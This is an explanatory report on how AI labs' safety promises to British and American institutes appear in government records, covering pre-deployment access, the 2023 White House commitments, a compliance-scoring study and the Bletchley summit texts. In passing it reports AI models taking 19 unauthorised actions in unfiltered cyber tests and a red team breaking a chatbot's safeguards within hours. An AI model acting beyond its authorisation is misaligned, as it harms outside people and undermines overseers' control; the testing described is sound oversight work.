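# Government records of what AI labs promised states and safety institutes

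## How a company's promise enters the government record

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have promised the British and American governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, let government scientists examine models before public release, and publish information about safety. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which a company makes publicly to a government and which no law enforces as such. The evidence for them is in summit papers, speeches, answers to members of parliament, memoranda, newspaper stories and unpublished agreements. These records are often inconsistent with one another. To interpret them, a reader needs to know something about the parties, what "access" to a model involves, and who chose the wording of each document.

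### The companies and the institutes

Six companies come up repeatedly: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. People in the field call them labs. The promises mostly concern their frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are at or near the most capable of their time.

The labs made many of these promises to two government bodies, one British and one American, and both have changed their names more than once. The British one grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to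 the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. It became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which is also abbreviated AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also changed departments. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Its page on GOV.UK, the government's website, gives the new parent department, but its own website still gives the old one.

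The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The federal government has since replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), and the centre's web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A news item on that page still uses CAISI, the name under which the centre announced its agreements with labs.

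AISI is much larger than CAISI. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's figures.

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI can make a lab hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. It adds that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records an earlier government undertaking to put AISI on a statutory footing, but that has not given the institute a power of access. AISI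 still relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and only legislation would change that.

### What pre-deployment access involves

Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test a model before its public release, while the lab can still fix what the testers find. AISI's red team, whose members act as attackers, recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

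The value of such a test depends on its terms. Labs keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers given an early version may be examining something that behaves differently from the product. The time allowed also matters. Six hours was enough for one attack on one set of safeguards, but the lab then needs days or weeks to fix the safeguards, and the testers need time to check the fixes.

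A lab usually adds filters to its model to block dangerous requests. Testing with the filters on shows roughly what a customer could extract, while testing with them off shows what the model could do if they failed. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes a set of cyber tests in July 2026 in which AISI switched off the companies' cyber filters and gave the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 actions that nobody had authorised, some of them involving real people and outside systems. These results are weak evidence about ordinary customer use, but a test with the filters on might have missed the behaviour. The article also raises a related choice between testing the base model alone and testing an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act.

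Someone must also decide who may publish the findings. AISI released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model, six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and its researchers do not learn how the labs train their top models. "Access" can therefore mean anything from a few days with a filtered chatbot to weeks with an unfiltered model and freedom to report on it.

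### The kinds of record

A promise can reach the public through eight kinds of document, and they differ in how closely they tie the company to the words.

| Record | Who writes it | Did the company approve the words? | Legal force | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly agreed text | Government and companies | Yes, if it signed or endorsed the text | Usually none | The government, often the companies too |
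| Chair's statement | The government hosting a meeting | Not necessarily | None | The host government |
| Press release or speech | Officials, or a minister's staff | Not necessarily; perhaps only its own quotation | None | The department that issued it |
| Statement to parliament | A minister with officials, or a witness | No, unless the witness comes from the company | Does not bind the company | Parliament |
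| Memorandum of understanding | Both sides | Yes, by signing | Usually none | Both sides; the government may publish it |
| Access agreement | The lab and the institute | Yes | Depends on its terms | Both sides, often in private |
| Answer to an information request | Officials at a public body | No, though officials may consult it | Binds the public body to answer, not the lab to its promise | The public body and the person who asked |
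| Press report | Journalists | No | None | The news outlet |

A jointly agreed text is the best public evidence of what a company accepted, but its wording is likely to be general because rival companies must all accept it. A chair's statement is weaker evidence because only the host government is responsible for its summary. The papers of the Bletchley summit include more than one kind of document, so establishing what the companies agreed there takes some care.

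Press releases make it even harder to tell what a company promised. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from 2 November 2023, opens by saying that "leading AI companies and nations" had backed the institute, and it lists Google DeepMind as a partner beside the United States and Singapore. A company could back the institute and partner with it without ever sending it an unreleased model. Some government papers about the labs record a request rather than a promise. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), for example, states that Britain had encouraged labs to publish their safety policies before the summit.

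Official texts can also differ from what was first delivered or published. GOV.UK labels *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), an October 2026 speech by the AI minister, as a transcript "exactly as it was delivered", but the text contains the marker "[POLITICAL]", apparently where officials cut a party-political passage. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) went to Parliament as a numbered paper in November 2023, and the web version was updated in January 2024. Anyone quoting such a page needs to note the version's date.

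Statements to Parliament carry more weight as evidence of what the government believes, because ministers must not knowingly mislead Parliament and should correct their errors. A minister can volunteer a written ministerial statement, answer a written parliamentary question, speak in a debate, or give oral evidence to a committee. Oral evidence may first circulate as a rough transcript. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), in which Narayan describes AISI's pre-release work, carries a warning that neither members nor witnesses have had the chance to correct it.

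Ministers can also decline to answer. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary answers. But Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. Three weeks later, at the hearing transcribed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave the institute access to their recent core frontier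 models, according to eWEEK.

In all these cases the government was describing the companies' conduct, but Parliament can also hear from the companies directly. On 13 October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered MPs' questions, including on how they work with AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced the session in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

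A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually without legal force. Both sides sign it, so the company almost certainly approved the wording, but a memorandum about joint research need not mention unreleased models. Detailed terms are more likely to appear in an access agreement, which governs how a lab shares models for testing. The public often learns of these agreements only through an announcement. For example, NIST announced CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, and said the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. Outsiders who have seen neither the old agreements nor the new ones cannot tell what changed.

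People can request such texts under freedom of information law. In Britain, anyone may write to a public body to request information it holds, and the body normally has 20 working days to reply. It must release the information unless a legal exemption applies. A comparable American law covers federal agencies such as NIST. These laws cover documents that a company sent to the government, but not files that only the company holds, and they do not require officials to create a record where none exists. A refusal can still be informative if it confirms that a document exists, though the law sometimes lets a body decline to say whether it does.

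Press reports often supply what official papers omit, such as a lab's refusal or a private request from a government, but readers usually cannot question the source. These reports can also enter the official record. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee expressed concern over Politico's reports that AISI could not access some labs' models. In 2026, an opposition leader raised with the prime minister in the Commons a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Repeating a claim in Parliament gives it prominence and may force a reply, but does not independently confirm it.

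### One sentence, and what it leaves open

Suppose a government press release said, "The companies agreed to give the institute access to their models before release." A reader would need to question almost every word, even though the sentence sounds definite.

In a government record, "the companies" could mean everyone at the meeting or only the three labs most often named. "Agreed" may mean that a company signed something, or that an executive nodded at a dinner. From late 2023 until February 2025, Britain and the United States each had an AI Safety Institute, so "the institute" could mean either one, and a promise to one was not a promise to the other.

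"Their models" might cover every model or only the most powerful. As eWEEK reports it, Narayan's phrase in July 2026 was "core" frontier models, so there may be others that AISI never saw. "Before release" could mean two months before or the day before. A promise tied to public release also might never apply to a model that a lab uses only internally or shares with selected customers. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from the public.

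The sentence doesn't cover conditions, such as whether the filters are removed or whether the lab can block publication. It also doesn't give an end date, so the promise might apply only to the next model or last until a new government renegotiates it.

A version that an outsider could check would be much longer. It might read: "Lab A will give AISI the final version of each new frontier model at least 30 days before anyone outside the company uses it, and will turn filters off on request. AISI may publish its findings on release day. Either side may withdraw with 90 days' public notice."

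### Did the lab promise, did it deliver, and can the public tell?

People arguing about these cases often confuse three questions. The first is whether a lab made a promise, which depends on what it wrote, signed or publicly accepted. The second is whether the lab kept the promise, which depends on whether a specific model reached a specific institute by a given date and on the agreed terms. The third is whether the public can judge either point, which requires someone to have disclosed the relevant facts.

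A government's access to a model does not prove that the lab had promised access. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, but Anthropic could have offered that model as a one-off favour. A lab that gives no access has broken a promise only if it had made one that covered that model.

Official figures seldom show whether labs kept their promises. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since its founding (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan also said that the institute tests models both before and after release, so the total does not show how many it received early. In April 2026 the minister again gave the figure as over 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The number may have grown in between, or officials may have repeated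 the old figure. The refusal of January 2026 does not show how many of the four labs, if any, had given AISI their latest models.

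## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce eight promises. Among other things, the companies promised to test their most powerful new models, guard them against theft and publish reports on them. The government published the full text, researchers later scored the companies against it, and archives and libraries hold copies of the documents. Few promises from AI companies to a government are so well documented publicly, but it is still hard to say which models the promises cover or whether the companies kept them.

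### Who signed, and what they signed

The first seven companies to make the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House fact sheet, which the think tank CNAS (2023) republished with comments from its researchers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI is not among these 16 companies.

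Neither version of the White House's text carries a signature, a date or the name of any company, although people usually say that the companies "signed" the commitments, and the White House used that word for Apple. The July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mentions only "several companies" that are making commitments "today". The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, doesn't include even that. Readers need the separate fact sheets to find out who promised what, and when.

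Even so, the companies almost certainly accepted the wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight that have publicly discussed how their conduct relates to the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

Summaries of the commitments tend to be stronger than the text. In the September fact sheet, the companies commit to security testing of their systems before release. The text asks for a testing regime "for all major public releases", which implies testing beforehand but does not require it. In the fact sheet, the companies also commit to sharing information with governments, while in the text they commit to "work toward" sharing and to engage with governments "as appropriate". AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) described some of the commitments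 as calling for third-party oversight. The text provides for outside experts to test models but creates no body to oversee the companies.

Neither version commits the companies to giving the government access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to that a year later, in separate deals with the US AI Safety Institute.

### Which models, and for how long

Two clauses near the top of the July text limit all the commitments that follow. Under the first, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The text's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Those commitments therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day of the announcement.

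The September wording compared new models with the company's own best model instead of the industry frontier. This was sensible because a company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model that the July wording covered. Under either version, the commitments don't cover a new model weaker than the company's own best, even if millions of people use it.

The scope of both versions also depends on what "current" means. If it refers to 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If it refers to the time of each release, a July signatory could release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without having to report on it. The text leaves unclear which meaning applies and whether the first seven companies adopted the September wording. The 2024 fact sheet does not identify which version Apple accepted.

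The September version also added qualifications. Testing and information sharing should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, so a company could cite a contract to justify not sharing something. Companies need to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to what a model can do and how people use it.

Under the second clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause sets no end date or withdrawal procedure, and it names nobody to judge whether a new law qualifies. It is also unclear whether the law has to be federal. This now matters in practice because Anthropic's December 2025 framework for complying with SB 53, a California law, covers how the company protects its model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them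 can run the model. A law might replace the commitment on securing weights but not the one on watermarking, and the text does not specify whether the promises end one at a time or all together.

CNAS researcher Michael Depp observed that the administration had mostly produced nonbinding statements on AI safety, and that going further would require Congress to act. In its preamble to the July text, the White House similarly described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

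### The eight commitments

The commitments vary widely in how much they require. Some describe an action that an outsider could check for, while others only state an aim.

| Commitment | Most definite act in the text | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Use staff and independent experts to test each major new model in scope | How much testing is enough, and which releases are "major" |
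| 2. Sharing information on risks | Set up or join a forum on safety standards | Whether members must share anything there |
| 3. Securing model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats, store weights securely | How an outsider could confirm any of it |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Offer a bounty, contest or prize, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | The size of the reward and who may take part |
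| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Build a watermark or a record of origin, and a tool that detects the company's own output | The deadline |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model in scope | How much a company may withhold as too dangerous to publish |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | What would count as enough |
| 8. Using AI on society's greatest challenges | None | What would count as enough |

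The sixth commitment is the easiest to check because it calls for a published report and lists what the report should contain: the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on things like fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may omit findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The White House's own preamble describes a duty to make test results public and includes no such exception.

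The third commitment is just as definite about what companies must do, but all of those actions take place inside the company. The second requires much less than its title suggests. A company must join a forum that "can" help members share information about emerging risks, but no member has to share any. The first falls between the other two. It lists five kinds of danger for testers to consider, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, but calls only for "significant attention" to them.

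The last two commitments are general aims. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who handle product abuse), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Under the eighth, they agree to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI. Most large technology companies could have claimed to be doing several of these things before July 2023.

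### Turning a promise into a score

Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published their study in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the text's wording. With 16 companies, that gave 480 company-indicator pairs to score.

For each company and indicator, the researchers looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They started with blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and similar documents, then searched for more with Perplexity. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

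The vaguest commitments needed the most interpretation. For example, to credit a company with empowering its trust and safety teams, the researchers required it to identify such a team explicitly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described teams with a role in product launches or the power to block malicious users. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

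The researchers scored "protecting children" roughly by whether a company worked with organisations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, or built tools that make such abuse harder. They gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for its partnerships, although the researchers acknowledge that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

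These are reasonable readings, but the White House never published them and the companies never agreed to them. Another team could have chosen different tests and produced a different ranking. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because companies passed about half the indicators and two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers settled each disagreement through discussion, and they name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the difficulty.

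### How the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. Averages for the individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
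|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The score for marking content is high partly because companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images received full marks by default. Among the eight companies that make models that produce audio or images, the average was still about 84%, higher than for any other commitment.

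The last row has two sets of figures because the paper reports two. Its abstract gives an average of 17% for securing weights and puts 11 companies, including Palantir, at zero. Its results section gives an average of 22.9%, and its detailed scores show Palantir with full marks. The researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Those three points account for the difference between the averages. The lower figure is the better guide, since Palantir's full marks were not based on evidence about its security. Leaving Palantir out would give an average of about 18%.

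Only five companies earned any points from evidence about the security of their model weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

Scores were also low for red-teaming, which many would consider the central promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all five kinds of danger. They were also the only two to score for sharing information with government, because they had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, the definite act in the second commitment, because all belonged to that institute's consortium.

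Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September ones, averaging 69% against 45%. The two higher-scoring groups largely overlap, since all six forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%. Forum membership also directly earned companies points on up to two indicators, but two points out of 30 explain only a small part of the gap.

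None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. The Perplexity query covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could turn up work from before the White House event. A company with an established safety team would have scored well without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions partly so that the public can see whether a pledge made any difference.

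### What a zero means

A score based on public evidence measures what a company disclosed as well as what it did. A company that guards its model weights extremely well might score zero if it says nothing about it.

Several companies scored zero on items for which there was some public evidence. Adobe said publicly that it conducts internal red-teaming of Firefly, its image generator, but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the testers covered. Stability AI described red-teaming in the documentation for its flagship model but did not distinguish internal testing from external, so it scored zero for internal red-teaming. OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, with the note "No evidence found", although the source cited beside that note is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees".

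Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. They still think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the promises were public and high-profile and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. Using only a company's own documents also lets each company control its score by deciding what to publish. They accept that full openness about how companies protect their weights could weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests to them that the others could say more without harm.

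This is a good argument for disclosure, but a zero still isn't evidence of a broken promise. The abstract describes "systemically poor performance" on securing weights, which goes further than the method allows. The researchers found only that most of the companies had published nothing specific enough to earn a point. The objection has little force for public reporting, because the companies promised to publish that information.

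The scoring of bug bounties has a separate flaw. The fourth commitment lets companies either set up a bounty, contest or prize, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option its own indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing one of them scored only 50%. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta are all in this position. If either option had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

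A company can also lose points for a model that its promise may never have covered. The July wording covers only models beyond the industry frontier. Few people would have placed Microsoft's small Phi-4 model there, but the researchers scored it as the company's flagship. They accept that models other than the flagships may fall within scope, but they don't remove flagships that may fall outside it.

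The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because the researchers accepted published statements as sufficient evidence and did not inspect the practices behind them. They did reject some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

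In an earlier check, for the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and public reporting. Asking companies directly can reveal things they have not published, but it still relies on their word. The White House created no mechanism for checking either the companies' public disclosures or their private answers.

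### The documents after January 2025

The Biden administration's pages were removed from the live White House site when the administration changed in January 2025. The National Archives now keeps them on a separate site, including both versions of the commitments and the fact sheet on Apple. Links to whitehouse.gov in articles from 2023 may therefore no longer work, in which case readers have to look for the same pages on the archive site.

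According to a banner on the archived site, its contents are historical material "frozen in time", the site is no longer updated, and links to other websites and some internal links may not work. Broken links are a particular problem here because the companies' names and their promises are in separate files. A reader who finds only the September text cannot tell from it that it dates from September or applies to Adobe and Nvidia.

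Other institutions kept copies of the fact sheets. The Australian National University saved the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on 28 July 2023, a week after its release. This copy is especially useful because it predates the change of administration by 18 months, so anyone can use it to check whether the wording has changed. The US Government Publishing Office catalogued the same document for the federal depository libraries. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, has a plain-text version, with a warning that it is unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts holds the White House fact sheet on Apple.

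The archived text of the commitments does not show whether they still hold. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but that order was a separate, later instruction to federal agencies. The companies made the commitments, and the text ties their end to new regulation, without mentioning who is president. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the commitments "were not undone" when the order was rescinded, though they cite no official statement to that effect. Even a White House declaration that the commitments had lapsed would not clearly settle the matter, because the text gives no official the power to end them.

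The companies' own statements are better evidence of whether they still consider themselves bound. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it tracks its voluntary pledges. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that this wasn't "a change in substance" and that the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The article also reports that several unnamed technology companies had confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments were unchanged.

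By late August 2025, Anthropic's hub again listed the White House commitments, fourth of eight entries, after a G7 code of conduct and two sets of promises made in Seoul. The company also keeps old versions of the page, but their dates may be unreliable. One version that includes the commitments gives 19 November 2024 as its last update, yet it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025.

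## What the Bletchley documents say the companies agreed

The White House commitments have a fixed text, though it binds the companies only loosely. Britain has no equivalent for 2023. Between May and November of that year, the government gave several accounts of what AI companies had agreed to do, and they differ on whether the companies promised to let a British institute test their models before release. A minister told Parliament that they had, but the Bletchley Park summit's statement on testing, which names the companies, contains no such promise.

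### Early, priority and privileged access

The first account dates from 24 May 2023, when Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is labelled a "joint statement", so the companies probably approved it, although it reads like an official's note and calls British policy "our approach". The executives agreed to help British policy keep up with the technology. They also agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, but that commitment appears in a paragraph about building up AI capability and improving public services. The statement mentions safety measures only as a topic of discussion and does not mention access to models.

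Access first appears in the record less than three weeks later, on 12 June, when Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the same three labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access means seeing a model before the public does, but priority access could mean better service on a model already on sale, such as higher usage limits. Because of the "or", a lab could have kept this promise without showing the government an unreleased model. Sunak did not specify which models the promise covered, when it would start or who would receive the access, though the taskforce was the obvious recipient. The published speech contains no statement from the labs.

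A week before the summit, Prime Minister Sunak told an audience at the Royal Society that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", and called this unique in the world (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

At least one company, Anthropic, confirmed part of this. Three days after the summit, it wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that the institute's experts had already been privately testing models from labs including its own. It called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government. The post does not make clear whether the experts had access to any model before its release.

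### The safety policies of October 2023

In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced the results on 27 October and named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's list of the policies includes a seventh, Inflection, which presumably replied late. The list links to the policies on the companies' websites rather than reproducing them, so a company could revise its policy without changing anything on GOV.UK.

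The government's request listed nine areas, including model testing, the security of model weights and information sharing. Google DeepMind's reply refers to seven. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a review by a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describes most of the requests as reasonable but lists priorities that no company policy could address. Access for government testers was not one of the nine areas, though the companies could naturally have mentioned it when answering the questions on testing and information sharing.

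Of the three labs Sunak named in June, Google DeepMind came closest to confirming his account. In its reply, Google DeepMind (2023) listed "structured model access for selected researchers" among the subjects it was working on with the taskforce. It added that it was giving structured access to one of its leading models so that outsiders could build up their ability to test such systems. This supports the claim that some access existed, but it concerns a single model, which may already have been public, and Google DeepMind made no promise about later ones.

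OpenAI (2023) wrote at length about outside testing without mentioning the British government. Before releasing GPT-4, it had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine early versions for signs that the model could copy itself and gather resources. It had also given outside experts early access to DALL-E 3, an image generator. OpenAI chose these pre-deployment testers itself. A companion post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, presented the document as an account of the company's progress on safety, including its work on the White House commitments.

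Anthropic had sent its answers to the government in a letter dated 5 October, according to the cover page, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the answer on testing, names the Alignment Research Center and a Stanford University benchmarking project as outside evaluators, and mentions an unnamed contractor that tested for misuse relevant to national security. It argues that democratic governments should play a larger role in testing, but the only government body it proposes for that role is NIST. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying new models if its safety procedures fell behind, under a policy it was "unilaterally adopting". This was a serious public promise, but Anthropic could rewrite it without asking Britain.

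The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored the policies against best practice. Anthropic received 82% and Amazon 58%. Amazon lost marks partly because it did not consider sharing more information with governments or commit to outside audits. A week later, the testing statement included Amazon's cloud division in its list of companies.

These replies are only weak evidence that no promise existed, because the companies were answering questions about their internal policies and may have left out confidential arrangements. Anthropic did not mention the British testers in its letter, though they were testing its models by early November at the latest and may have started before the company wrote the letter.

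### One text for countries, another for countries and companies

The summit produced two main texts, which later writers often confuse. The Bletchley Declaration, of 1 November, sets out a shared view of the risks of frontier AI and commits countries to work together to understand them. Its full title attributes it to "Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit", and 28 governments signed it, including those of the United States and China. It places a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of frontier AI, but no company signed it.

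The second text came out of a smaller session the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union, but not China. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as "industry leaders". People usually mean this document when they refer to the companies' Bletchley agreement.

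The form of *Safety Testing* leaves it uncertain whether the companies consented to it. The PDF is headed "Statement by the Chair", which makes the United Kingdom the only apparent author, and it has no signature block. The companies may well have seen and approved the wording, since the British government would have been taking a risk by attributing statements to ten firms without their approval while their executives were in the building.

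Within a week the government gave four more accounts of the same session. On 2 November it published a general summary of the summit, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), and a press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (UK Government). Sunak closed the event the same day with a speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On 9 November Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, made written ministerial statement HCWS21, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). UK Parliament's Lords copy shows that the House of Lords received the same text that day.

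The table compares the key wording in these records and the earlier ones.

| Date in 2023 | Record | What the companies did, in its words | Promise of access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Joint statement | "agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce" | No |
| 12 June | London Tech Week speech | "committed to give early or priority access" | Possibly, depending on "early" |
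| 26 October | Royal Society speech | "already trusted the UK with privileged access" | No; it describes existing access |
| 2 November | Chair's statement on testing | "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing | No |
| 2 November | Press release | "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing" | No; it leaves open who tests |
| 2 November | Closing speech | agreed to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" | Implied |
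| 2 November | Chair's summary | made "commitments" to work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing" | Yes |
| 9 November | HCWS21 | the same as the chair's summary | Yes |

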